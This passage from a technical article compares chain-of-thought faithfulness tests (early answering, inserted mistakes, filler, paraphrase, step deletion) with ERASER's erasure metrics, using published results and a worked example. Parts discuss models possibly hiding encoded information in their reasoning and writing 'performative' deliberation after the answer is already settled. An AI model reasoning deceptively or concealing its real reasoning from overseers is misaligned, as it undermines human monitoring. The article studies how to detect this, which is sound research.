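| HellaSwag | 71 | 66 | −4.69 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | 59 | 63 | 4.38 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA | 82 | 84 | 2.71 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
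| ARC Challenge | 88 | 90 | 2.28 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy | 96 | 96 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The results varied widely by task. On AQuA, the full chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, and answers from partial chains seldom matched the final answer until the last two sentences. On OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time. The tasks rank in almost the same order on both tests, which is some evidence that the tests measure something in common.

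Adding mistakes produced a higher AOC than early answering on every task. The mistakes may have been more disruptive than cutting the reasoning short. Part of the difference may also come from the procedure, because the model writes a new ending after each mistake, and a new ending can change the answer even when the beginning has no errors.

### Dependence without improvement

We can't tell how much a model depends on its chains from how much they improve its accuracy. The clearest evidence is LogiQA, which came second on both tests even though the chain raised accuracy there by only about one point. This can happen because a chain can turn right answers wrong as well as wrong answers right. If it corrects 13 answers in every 100 and makes 12 right ones wrong, it has changed 25 answers for a gain of one point. On HellaSwag the chain lowered accuracy, yet the AOC was still higher than on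 several tasks where the chain helped.

Lanham and colleagues describe the correlation between AOC and accuracy gain as small, but its size depends heavily on AQuA, which has by far the highest values of both. For early answering, the linear correlation is about 0.7 across all eight tasks and about −0.1 without AQuA. Eight tasks are too few to settle the general relationship, though LogiQA alone shows that a chain can affect the answer without improving it. ARC Easy's tiny gain and tiny AOC are also easy to misread, because the model was already right 96% of the time without a chain, which left little room for either.

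Lanham and colleagues suggest that AQuA and LogiQA scored highest because the model was bad at these tasks without a chain of thought and so relied on it more. They also consider whether logical and mathematical answers may follow more clearly from the stated steps, but they doubt that the task alone explains the result, because the scores also varied with model size.

### Dots and rewording

The filler test replaced the chain with a string of "..." tokens, varying its length in steps of five tokens from zero to the length of the longest of the 100 chains for that question. If the chain helped merely by giving the model more computation, accuracy should have risen as the string got longer. It didn't rise on any task, and on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA it fell slightly when the string was long. Lanham and colleagues suspect it fell because long runs of dots were unlike anything in the model's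 training. Deletion tests on classifiers have the same problem.

This is good evidence that the model could not use the dots for useful computation, but weaker evidence about real chains of thought. A model not trained to reason over dots might still do some unstated computation while it processes ordinary sentences, and replacing those sentences with dots would remove that computation along with the stated reasoning.

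In the paraphrase test, another model reworded the first sentence of the chain of thought, then the first two, and so on. This model wasn't given the question, so it was unlikely to improve the reasoning. After each rewording, the original model finished the chain and answered the question. On almost every task, accuracy was about the same as with the original chains, so the exact wording probably wasn't responsible for the accuracy gains from chain-of-thought reasoning.

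The testers reworded only the opening of the chain of thought because the last sentences usually state the answer. Even if reworded, a sentence such as "Therefore, the correct answer is choice (C)" would presumably lead the model to choose C again, so paraphrasing the whole chain would have shown very little.

The drawback is that the model writes the end of the chain itself and could rebuild any hidden information that the paraphrase destroyed. Lanham and colleagues checked for this by measuring how often the model reached its original answer as they reworded more of the chain. For most tasks, the match with the original answer rose steadily. It would not have risen if the model had relied on an encoded message, because the rewording would have erased the progress made up to that point. Six-sentence chains on AQuA and LogiQA were a partial exception, with a smaller rise over the early sentences,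 but the accuracy results suggest that any encoding there did little to improve performance.

### What the tests could not settle

Lanham and colleagues don't claim that passing all four tests makes a chain faithful. Each test is meant to rule out one kind of failure. Because the researchers had no independent view of how the model reached its answers, they couldn't know whether their list of failures was complete, or how much weight to give each test when two gave conflicting results.

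Showing whether a model's reasoning is post-hoc doesn't settle whether it is faithful. A model might work out the answer internally and then write down the steps it used, which would make the reasoning post-hoc but still accurate. It might also depend heavily on its chain of thought but leave out something else that influenced its answer. Lanham and colleagues claim only that reasoning has fewer ways to be unfaithful if it isn't post-hoc.

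The scores also come from a particular kind of model, a 175-billion-parameter assistant trained on human feedback. Lanham and colleagues expected models without that training to follow their own text more closely. In a further experiment, writing a chain of thought changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter assistant more often than those of the larger one on seven of the eight tasks. The AOC of 0.02 on ARC Easy describes one assistant in 2023, whose chains were about four sentences long, and shouldn't be quoted as a measure of how faithful chains of thought are in general.

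### From tasks to single answers

An AOC describes a whole task, so it doesn't show whether a particular chain mattered. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapted three of the tests to individual questions. Their version of early answering finds the first step after which the model gives its final answer. If this is step 3 of a four-step chain, they count three quarters of the chain as faithful. This score is easy to interpret, but a lucky guess can distort it. A model that happens to guess its final answer after step 1, switches to another after step 2 and returns to the first after step 4 would score only one quarter.

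Lobo and colleagues also paraphrased the last steps of the chain, whereas Lanham and colleagues had paraphrased the first. Whenever one of those last steps states the answer, the result has the weakness that Lanham's 2023 design was meant to avoid. Lobo and colleagues used their tests to study the effects of *fine-tuning*, further training on a narrower task, and found that it lowered faithfulness on average over four datasets.

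Another change was to measure how much the model's confidence changes, since a chain of thought can affect that confidence without changing the model's top answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, score early answering, filler and added mistakes by the absolute change in the probability of the original answer, so an edit that raises the model's confidence in that answer also counts as evidence of faithfulness. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, keep the sign of the change, so only a fall in probability counts.

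Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, compare three scores. Write $z$ for the probability of the original answer with the full chain and $z'$ for its probability after the edit. The scores are

$$\Delta p = z - z'$$

$$\Delta \log p = \log z - \log z'$$

and a *flip*, which is 1 if another answer becomes the most probable and 0 otherwise. If an edit lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.60, there is no flip, but $\Delta p$ is 0.39 and $\Delta \log p$ is 0.50. The logarithm helps most once the original answer has collapsed. A fall from 0.99 to 0.01 and a fall from 0.99 to 0.0001 both give a $\Delta p$ of about 0.98 or 0.99, while $\Delta \log p$ is 4.6 for one and 9.2 for the other.

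The edits have changed along with the scores, and tests with the same name now do noticeably different things.

| Test | Lanham and colleagues | Lobo and colleagues | Resck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut after each sentence in turn | Cut after each step, find the first match | Keep the first third |
| Filler | Replace the chain with dots of varying length | Replace the steps after a given point | Replace every character with a dot |
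| Adding mistakes | One wrong sentence, then a new ending | Not used | One word swapped for its opposite, original ending kept |
| Paraphrase | Reword the opening, then a new ending | Reword the last steps | Reword the first three quarters, then a new ending |

Zaman and Srivastava use an even simpler test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). They replace the entire chain with "..." and call the chain faithful if the answer changes. They use a single "..." because their earlier work found repeated filler less reliable.

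These choices matter when we compare results. Resck and colleagues found that their paraphrases changed 16% of answers, while their one-word mistakes changed only 8%. Lanham and colleagues take a changed answer after a paraphrase as a sign that the model relied on wording. Resck and colleagues instead treat their paraphrases as another kind of damage to the chain, because the paraphrases departed a good deal from the original text despite instructions to keep the meaning. The one-word mistakes also left the ending in place, and a model may take its answer from an intact conclusion despite earlier errors. These findings are compatible with the 2023 result, which was about accuracy, because individual answers can change in both directions while accuracy stays level, as they did on LogiQA.

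In their main experiment, they asked four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters the same questions in eight languages. On questions that mostly require knowledge, a one-word mistake noticeably lowered the probability of the original answer in 4% of English cases and 35% of Yoruba ones. They suggest that the models could often recall the answer in English but had to rely on their reasoning in Yoruba. Only about a third of the Yoruba responses contained a usable chain and answer, so the 35% figure may not be representative of Yoruba responses in general.

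Sun and colleagues give a reason not to average the tests into one faithfulness score. They trained three small models to write chains of thought that did better on one of the four tests, then measured the other three. Training for one test improved another in about two-thirds of the combinations of test, model and training method (45 of 72 on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA). They conclude that the tests measure related but distinct properties, which fits Lanham and colleagues' uncertainty about how to weigh them.

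### Longer chains in reasoning models

*Reasoning models* are language models trained to write long chains before they reply, largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In these chains, the model often starts one approach, drops it and starts another. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 11 steps on school maths problems in English and about 232 on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Results from four-sentence chains are a poor guide to chains that long.

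Early answering transfers most easily, since testers can still cut the text anywhere and make the model answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On a corrected version of MMLU, the forced answers usually matched the models' final answers, even at the start of the chain. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the match rate started much lower and rose gradually.

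Boppana and colleagues also gave the partial chains to another language model and asked it whether the reasoning had settled on an answer. On MMLU, this second model couldn't identify the answer until well after the forced answers had become accurate. They call such reasoning *performative*, because the text still reads as deliberation when the model writing it is already close to certain. For DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond, the second model's accuracy and the accuracy of the forced answers improved at nearly the same rate. The truncation results for the DeepSeek-R1 imitators are similar. On school maths, accuracy rose well before the correct answer appeared in the chain, but on AIME it usually stayed low until late in the chain.

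The split between easy and hard tasks therefore reappears in much stronger models, although MMLU's position has changed. It was in the middle of the 2023 table, but for these two models it is a task where the answer is available almost immediately.

Added mistakes are harder to interpret in reasoning models, because these models often check their own work. Under the 2023 scoring, an unchanged answer counts as evidence of post-hoc reasoning. But a model that writes that the inserted step is wrong, goes back and reaches its original answer again has read the chain and used it. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) changed the scoring to allow for this in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*. They inserted misleading steps into chains, for example one that moved every option label along by one place, so that A became B. A model passes if it explicitly rejects the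 step and keeps its conclusion, or if it follows the step and changes its conclusion to match. It fails if it accepts the new labels but still gives the old letter.

Six models passed between 46% and 58% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, and between 49% and 68% on a set of factual questions from MMLU, averaged over the kinds of inserted step. The phrasing of the step made a large difference. On GPQA-Diamond, QwQ-32B handled the moved labels consistently 40% of the time when the step looked like ordinary forward reasoning, and 69% of the time when the same change was phrased as a second thought about earlier work. Another language model classified each step as rejected or followed, so its errors would affect these rates.

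Reasoning models also tend to write a further explanation between the main chain and the answer. Xiong and colleagues found that this explanation often adds new reasoning, and that the final answer often differs from the chain's conclusion. If a tester edits only the main chain, the answer may therefore stay the same because the model made up for the edit in the explanation.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether models take up a mistake in the chain by putting a wrong number into its last sentence and counting how often the model answered with exactly that number. This count is more informative than a drop in accuracy, which could come from general confusion. Accuracy can also fail to drop because the model was usually wrong to begin with, as happened in Swahili and Telugu. The models copied the wrong number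 less often in English than in other languages.

Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* used a different design to test paraphrasing on one of the company's own reasoning models. Rewording each paragraph as the model writes it is a poor test, since the unfamiliar text may distract the model. In its experiments, just asking a model to divide its thoughts into blocks, with no rewording, lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 7%. The researchers therefore had another model paraphrase 10,000 correct chains from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then trained one copy of the underlying base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases.

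The copies trained on original and paraphrased chains did almost equally well on MATH. If the original wording had carried information that the reasoning needed, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. Anthropic acknowledges that paraphrasing could leave some encoding intact, and the experiment covers only mathematics. A cruder attempt to break any code, by randomly deleting 20% of the words from the chains before training, was inconclusive. It hurt performance badly, but it hurt just as much when the chains had already been paraphrased, so the damage may only show that a model learns poorly from text with missing words. In a version of the filler test, training a copy to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering gave poor results.

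## Which chain-of-thought test corresponds to which erasure metric?

Most chain-of-thought tests delete or replace some text and then look at the answer, much as ERASER's metrics do, so we can write both in the same notation and compare them. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) already applies part of ERASER to chains of thought, either by removing a step and asking for a new answer or by showing the model only some of the steps. We derived the test-by-test match below from the definitions, and it is not a published result.

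### A shared notation

A model assigns probability $m(y \mid x, c)$ to answer $y$ given the question $x$ and a chain $c$ of steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$. As in ERASER, $y$ is the model's own answer, right or wrong, which here is its answer after the full chain. The probability of the same answer with an empty chain, $\varnothing$, is $m(y \mid x, \varnothing)$.

To apply ERASER's formulas, we can treat the question and the chain together as the input, and the chain as the rationale. Deleting the rationale leaves the question, so comprehensiveness becomes

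$$m(y \mid x, c) - m(y \mid x, \varnothing)$$

Removing the whole chain is the same as early answering with 0% of the chain, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* points out. When Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes, they counted only how often the answer changed between no chain and the full chain. This took less compute than running the early answering and mistake tests in full, and it predicted the results of both well. The match with ERASER is close, except that in ERASER the model did not write the deleted text.

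Sufficiency is harder to carry over. Keeping only the rationale would mean hiding the question:

$$m(y \mid x, c) - m(y \mid c)$$

None of the four standard tests does this, and the result would often be uninformative. Chains usually end by stating the answer, so a model could copy "choice (D)" from the last sentence without knowing the question. The chain would look almost perfectly sufficient even if the rest of it were nonsense, like the one-word rationale whose position reveals the label.

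Early answering keeps the question and the first $k$ steps, written $c_{\le k}$. The fall in probability is

$$m(y \mid x, c) - m(y \mid x, c_{\le k})$$

We can read this as the sufficiency of the first $k$ steps, given the question, or as the comprehensiveness of the steps that the tester cut off. ERASER's scores can also be read both ways, since the sufficiency score of a set of words is always the comprehensiveness score of all the other words. In ERASER, a small fall counts in the rationale's favour, because presenting a rationale implies that the other words matter less. In a chain, however, the steps after the cut are also part of the explanation, so a small fall suggests that some of the explanation was unnecessary. Lanham and colleagues therefore treat an early match with the final answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, although the same result would give the opening steps a good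 sufficiency score.

Step deletion is the cleanest match. The tester removes step $i$ and keeps the others, written $c_{-i}$:

$$m(y \mid x, c) - m(y \mid x, c_{-i})$$

Deleting one step from a chain of thought corresponds to comprehensiveness, with that step as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues mention similar measures that delete one word at a time from a text classifier's input, but they chose to delete words in groups because this takes much less computation. Computation is less of an obstacle with short chains, since a four-step chain needs only four deletions, whereas an average film review in ERASER would need 774.

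### The television question

Early answering and step deletion can give very different results, as the question about Huhulian televisions shows. The right answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2% (option D). Suppose the chain has three steps. Step 1 restates the 30%, step 2 multiplies to get 7.2%, and step 3 states that the answer is D. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Steps the model sees with the question | Probability of D |
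|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| Step 1 | 0.30 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 0.95 |
| Steps 1 and 3 (step 2 deleted) | 0.96 |
| All three | 0.98 |

In early answering, adding step 2 raises the probability of D from 0.30 to 0.95, an effect of 0.65. In step deletion, removing step 2 lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.96, an effect of 0.02.

Both numbers measure what step 2 adds to a partial chain, but the partial chains are different. In early answering, the model has only the restatement and still has to get from 30% and 24% to one of the options. In step deletion, it also has step 3, which is a *shortcut step* (a step that yields the answer by itself), so it can copy D without the calculation.

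Step 3 gets the same score on both tests, only 0.03, because deleting the last step is the same as stopping just before it. When either of two steps could supply the answer, early answering gives the first one a higher score, while deletion makes both look unimportant, as it did with "superb" and "excellent" in the film review.

The early answering values also add up to the effect of the whole chain (0.02 + 0.65 + 0.03 = 0.70), but the deletion values need not. Here they would add up to 0.70 only if deleting step 1 lowered the probability by 0.65, which is unlikely for a step that only repeats part of the question.

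A deletion score of 0.02 shows that the rest of the finished chain is enough to produce the answer without the calculation in step 2. The calculation may still have influenced the answer. The model presumably wrote "D" in step 3 because step 2 came to 7.2%, and deleting step 2 leaves that "D" in place.

Low deletion scores are common in real chains. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports deleting one step at a time from four models' chains on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and having a judge produce an answer from what remained. For every model and difficulty level, more than 90% of the steps could be deleted without changing the judge's answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also found that removing or altering a single step seldom had a meaningful effect. It attributes this to redundancy, since the model can still recover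 the answer from other steps.

The other steps may do more than state the answer. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) describes removing every sentence that stated the answer before giving the chain to a model. Those sentences did not account for most of the gain in accuracy. The experimenters also took out words that the chain shared with the correct option and swapped in words from a wrong option, which the model then chose only about 6–8% of the time.

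The television chain would also pass the first check. With step 3 removed, D still has a probability of 0.95, because 7.2% matches only one option. The check therefore shows that the model doesn't need the stated answer, but not whether the stated answer alone would be enough. Testing that would require removing the calculation and keeping the stated answer. The word swaps are better evidence against simple copying, though they changed the content of the reasoning and not the stated answer.

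### Where the match is looser

Adding mistakes also removes a step, but it puts something false in its place. If the mistaken step is $s'_i$ and the model then writes a new ending $c'$, the fall in probability is

$$m(y \mid x, c) - m(y \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, s'_i, c')$$

Inserting a mistake removes evidence, as deletion does, but it also supplies evidence for another answer. Removing the entire television chain lowers D to 0.28, but a wrong calculation that ends in 6% could lower it further by leading the model towards a different option. We therefore can't treat the result as a measure of the original step's importance. The model also writes a new ending after the mistake, which adds uncertainty. A tester could partly correct for this by letting the model continue from the same point without the mistake, then comparing the two sets of answers.

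In the paraphrase test, unchanged accuracy counts in a chain's favour, whereas an unchanged answer after deletion counts against it. The closest equivalent in ERASER would be the comprehensiveness of the wording alone, with a target of zero. The paraphrase test is therefore more of a control than an erasure metric, and adding its changed answers to those from the deletion tests would combine evidence against the chain with evidence for it.

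Filler text is best seen as a choice of what to put where the deleted text was. Write $d$ for a string of dots. The effect of the whole chain then splits into two parts:

$$m(y \mid x, c) - m(y \mid x, \varnothing) = [m(y \mid x, c) - m(y \mid x, d)] + [m(y \mid x, d) - m(y \mid x, \varnothing)]$$

The first bracket is comprehensiveness with dots as the replacement. The second is the effect of adding the dots. Lanham and colleagues measured this effect on accuracy and found that the dots did not help. If the second bracket is zero, replacing the chain with dots gives the same score as deleting it. If the dots lower the score, the second bracket is negative and the first overstates how much the chain contributed.

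There is also a theoretical reason to group filler with whole-chain removal. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) defines an edit as *erasing* if the text that replaces the chain depends on the question but not on what the chain said. Replacing the chain with nothing or with a fixed string of dots fits this definition. Cutting a chain short or shuffling its steps doesn't, because some of the original content remains. Resck and colleagues' version of filler, which replaces every character with a dot, doesn't quite fit either, because the number of dots still depends on the chain's length.

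The paper proves that after an erasing edit, a model can't be more accurate on a task than the best shallow computation, meaning one that can't carry out many operations in sequence. Accuracy must therefore fall by at least the gap between the model's normal accuracy and that limit. On a task that requires a long sequence of dependent operations, nearly all of the accuracy has to come from the content of the chain, and dots can't replace it. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for partial edits like early answering.

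The choice of replacement matters even for highlighted words. Basu and Chakraborty compared each rationale with 50 random sets of words of the same size and recorded the share it beat, which they call its win rate. They did this once by deleting the words outside the rationale and once by replacing them with words from other texts. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention-based rationales had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion, clearly better than random, but 42.6% with replacement, slightly worse than random. For Qwen 2.5 on the same data, the rates were nearly the same, at 77.3% and 77.5%.

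A meaningless symbol was worse than either. In a small test with GPT-2, an older language model, attention's win rate was 59.8% with deletion and 12.9% when a symbol for an unknown word filled the gaps. Rows of dots may be no more neutral than that symbol. Similar results from deletion and filler are better evidence than a result from only one of them.

They also compared their scores with ERASER's on chains of thought, using 120 combinations of model, task and metric. The verdicts differed in 53 of them, and in 49 of those only ERASER's was positive. In those cases, removing random steps often produced similarly high raw scores.

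Finally, early answering is like ERASER's deletion curve, except that ERASER removes the highest-scoring words first, while early answering removes the last steps first, whether or not they matter. The early answering curve therefore shows where in the chain the answer becomes available.

This makes the area over the curve depend on the order in which a model writes its steps. If we use probabilities in place of matching answers, the gaps for the television chain are 0.70, 0.68, 0.03 and 0, and the area is 0.35. If the model had instead done the multiplication before mentioning the 30%, and the multiplication alone had raised the probability of D to 0.95, the gaps would be 0.70, 0.03, 0.03 and 0. The area would drop to 0.14, although the chain would contain the same steps and have the same overall effect. To follow ERASER's curve more closely, a tester would need to score the importance of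 every step and remove the most important steps first.

The table shows which chain-of-thought test corresponds to which erasure metric. The last column describes what we would expect if the answer depended on the content of the chain.

| Test | Edit | Closest erasure metric | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-chain answer | Remove every step | Comprehensiveness of the whole chain | Large fall |
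| Early answering | Keep the first $k$ steps | Sufficiency of those steps given the question, or comprehensiveness of the rest | Large fall after early cuts, smaller after later ones |
| Step deletion | Remove one step, keep the others | Comprehensiveness of one step | A fall, unless other steps supply the same information |
| Adding mistakes | Replace one step, then a new ending | Comprehensiveness, with false content as the replacement | The answer follows the mistake, or the model corrects it |
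| Filler | Replace every step with dots | Comprehensiveness, with dots as the replacement | About the same as with no chain |
| Paraphrase | Reword the opening, then a new ending | None; it works as a control | No change in accuracy |
| Not among the standard tests | Hide the question, keep the chain | Literal sufficiency | Small fall, often because the chain states the answer |

### What "sufficiency" means in each literature

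Papers on chains of thought use "sufficiency" in several ways that don't match ERASER's. The most formal comes from the study of causation. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapted definitions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Write $y^*$ for the correct answer, $A_c$ for the answer the model would give with chain $c$, and $c'$ for a chain in which one step is different and the model has written a new ending. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that $c$ would produce the correct answer in a case where the model, with another chain or none, has got it wrong. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that $c'$ would produce a wrong answer in a case where $c$ has produced the right one. The *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, or PNS, combines them:

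$$\text{PNS} = P(A_c = y^*,\ A_{c'} \ne y^*)$$

In words, it is the probability that the model would be right with the original step and wrong without it. We can't observe this directly, because it concerns what the model would do in two versions of the same case. Yu and colleagues show that it reduces to something measurable if, in addition to a technical condition on how the model generates steps, the change never turns a wrong answer into a right one. They call this assumption *monotonicity*. In the notation used here,

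$$\text{PNS} = m(y^* \mid x, c) - m(y^* \mid x, c')$$

This has the same form as the score for adding mistakes, but uses the correct answer instead of the model's own. Without monotonicity, the difference in accuracy understates the PNS. In the earlier LogiQA illustration, the chain corrected 13 answers in every 100 and made 12 correct ones wrong. The difference in accuracy is therefore 0.01, but the PNS, the chance that the model is right with the chain and wrong without it, is 0.13.

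If the original chain always gives the correct answer, there are no wrong answers for the change to put right, so monotonicity holds automatically and the PNS is just $1 - m(y^* \mid x, c')$. Yu and colleagues use this version to remove unnecessary steps from chains:

1. Check that the full chain gives the correct answer. If it does, its probability of sufficiency counts as 1, and otherwise as 0.
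2. Take each step in turn, write an alternative to it, and have a model continue from there several times. The new text should differ in meaning from the original step and what followed it.
3. Have another model score each new chain for its logic and coherence as well as its answer. One minus the average score is the estimated PNS of the original step.
4. Keep the step if this estimate is above a chosen threshold, and drop it otherwise.

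If the television chain always gave D, and 3 of 10 continuations without the multiplication received full marks and the other 7 received none, the multiplication's estimated PNS would be 0.7. (These numbers are also invented.) That PNS is close to the multiplication's early answering value and far from its deletion value, because the continuations also replace step 3.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one version of the procedure cut the average chain written by Qwen 2.5 72B from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. Some of that gain may come from the procedure's access to the correct answer. On AIME competition problems, the procedure removed almost nothing, cutting the average from 12.5 steps to 12.3.

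The pruned chains were also useful as training data, with mixed results. After fine-tuning on 1,229 of them, a small model that imitates DeepSeek-R1 used 912 tokens per problem on MATH-500, down from 1,442, and its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.2%. Fine-tuning on the unpruned chains raised accuracy to 81.6% but saved no tokens. These results are about efficient reasoning, and they can't show how the model reached its answer when it wrote the original chain, because a pruned chain is an edited solution.

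Step-level scores use "sufficiency" in almost the opposite sense. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Basu and Chakraborty define necessity as the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency as the share of steps that recover the answer on their own. High sufficiency counts against a chain, because steps that are each enough to give the answer can't be building on each other. They combine the two measures as necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

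The television chain would score badly because deleting step 2 or step 3 leaves D as the answer, and deleting step 1 probably does too. Necessity is then 0, which makes the combined score 0 regardless of sufficiency. Yet the chain as a whole raised the probability of D from 0.28 to 0.98. A sentence can also count as sufficient without containing useful information if the model can already answer from the question alone.

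The tests in other papers keep more than one step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* removes every step except a selected group and checks what the model can do with that group. This test is the closest to ERASER because it keeps only a proposed subset of the chain. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies models that reason in internal states instead of text, and tests how many of these states the model needs before its answer can be read out. This measures the sufficiency of the opening part of the reasoning, as early answering does.

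| Use of "sufficiency" | What has to be enough | Which answer counts | What speaks for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER | The rationale alone | The model's own | A low score |
| Probability of sufficiency | The whole chain, where the model would otherwise be wrong | The correct one | A high score |
| Step-level score | Each step alone | The model's own | A low score |

In the table, a low ERASER score means that the rationale is enough, while a low step-level score means that single steps are not enough. The television chain is causally sufficient by Yu and colleagues' estimate simply because it leads to the right answer. Steps 2 and 3 are probably each enough to give D, so the chain's step-level sufficiency would be at least two thirds, which counts against the chain.

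## What changes when the explanation is not part of the input?

The words in a rationale come from whoever wrote the input, but a model writes its chain of thought itself. When a tester deletes "superb" and "wonderful" from a film review, the classifier loses evidence it can't get back, because nothing else in the review praises the acting or the ending. If a tester deletes the multiplication from the chain about Huhulian televisions, the model loses its working but still has all the evidence, since the 30% and the 24% are in the question.

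### The missing complement

If a classifier stays confident without the rationale, the rest of the input may also have supported the prediction. A chain of thought is not part of the input, so removing it leaves the whole question intact.

Yu and colleagues' original condition, that the label be distinctly more uncertain from the leftover words than from the rationale, therefore fits chains very badly. The leftover words are now the question. A well-posed maths question has one correct answer, so a perfect reasoner who had read it would have no uncertainty left, and no chain could meet the condition, however good its reasoning. (This follows from the definition and not from an experiment.)

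The condition makes sense again if the uncertainty is that of a particular model that can't multiply 24% by 30% without writing it down, but then it measures how much the writing helped that model. In the television example, removing the whole chain lowered the probability of D from 0.98 to 0.28. This fall of 0.70 means that the model couldn't do the calculation without writing it down, whereas for a classifier it would suggest that the rationale held most of the evidence. A model with better arithmetic might write the same chain, yet its probability of D might fall by only 0.05 when the chain is removed.

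To take evidence away from the model, a tester has to edit the question. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, compared edits to questions with edits to chains. To match the edits for strength, they used a scale from 0 (the reasoning is unaffected) to 3 (the text now clearly supports another option). Simple measures of changed meaning didn't work, because a large change, such as calling bacon a vegetable instead of a meat, may make no difference to the argument. A language model that saw the question and the chain did much better, and its ratings correlated with a person's at about 0.89.

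At equal strength, edits to the question generally affected the models more than edits to the chain. We would expect this if the models can rely on the question when their chain is damaged, though the comparison doesn't prove this is the reason.

Le and colleagues also rated chains from an earlier study, in which a language model had inserted a mistake into one step and left the others unchanged. In one chain, the step "Snow is warm, and it can be very sticky" came just before an unchanged step about sandals leaving your feet cold and wet. More than half of the edited chains in every dataset scored only 0 or 1. If a model keeps its answer after such a weak edit, we have little reason to think it ignored the chain.

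### When the chain contains the answer

A model can copy an answer stated in its chain, so a selection of steps can look sufficient without containing any reasoning. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues deal with this in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* by deleting shortcut steps and adding a second requirement, *attainability*.

They count a step as a shortcut if it meets any of these conditions:

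- The step is enough on its own for the model to give the correct answer.
- It contains the correct answer in the box that conventionally marks a final result.
- It announces an answer, as in "So the answer is -21".

They then look for a small set of steps that still leads to the correct answer. Write $T$ for the selected steps in their original order, $x$ for the question, $\sigma$ for a short prompt that asks for the answer, and $a^*$ for the correct answer. The model, $\phi$, answers $K = 5$ times, with some randomness, and sufficiency is the share of correct answers:

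$$\text{sufficiency}(T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left[\phi(x, T, \sigma) = a^*\right]$$

Unlike in ERASER, a high score is good. Attainability measures how plausibly the model would have written the selected steps after reading the question. It uses *perplexity* (PPL), which is higher when a model finds a text less likely. With $c$ for the full chain,

$$\text{attainability}(T) = 1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(T \mid x) - \text{PPL}(c \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(\sigma, a^* \mid x) - \text{PPL}(c \mid x)}$$

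The full chain scores 1, and a selection as unlikely as the bare answer scores 0. Suppose the full television chain has a perplexity of 2, the bare answer has 12, and steps 1 and 3 without the multiplication have 9. The attainability of steps 1 and 3 is then 1 − (9 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.3. The model could copy D from step 3, but it probably wouldn't have gone straight from the 30% to D.

A selection must score at least 0.8 on both measures, so at least four of the five sampled answers must be correct. On one dataset, attainability thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 gave similar results, while 0.99 forced the search to keep more steps.

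Checking attainability can't replace deleting shortcut steps, because perplexity is an average over tokens. If a step that suddenly states the answer were added to a chain of a hundred ordinary steps, the average would hardly change, so the selection could pass the attainability check even though the model copied the answer.

Nikankin and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, OLMo-3-7B-Think and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on two sets of maths problems, HARP and MATH-500. They kept only the problems that a model solved with a chain of thought and usually failed without one. Deleting the shortcut steps ruled out many of these chains because they no longer led to the correct answer. On HARP, about a third of the distilled models' chains still led to the correct answer, compared with 68% for GPT-OSS.

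The chains the filter removed did not necessarily work by copying. "24% of 30% is 7.2%" would count as a shortcut because it is enough to identify option D, but it is also the main calculation. The filter therefore removes some real reasoning along with the copying, and the results below apply only to the chains that remain.

For each surviving chain, they found the shortest opening stretch that passed both thresholds, called the *sufficient prefix*. They then removed steps from the prefix, reversing any removal that took either score below 0.8. They tried three ways of choosing which steps to remove first. One used the model's gradients to estimate how much each step influenced later ones, another had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge which steps mattered, and the third chose at random. The table gives the average percentage of the prefix that remained, so lower is better.

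| Dataset and search | GPT-OSS 20B | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 14B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, gradients | 23.0 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| HARP, random | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 24.1 |
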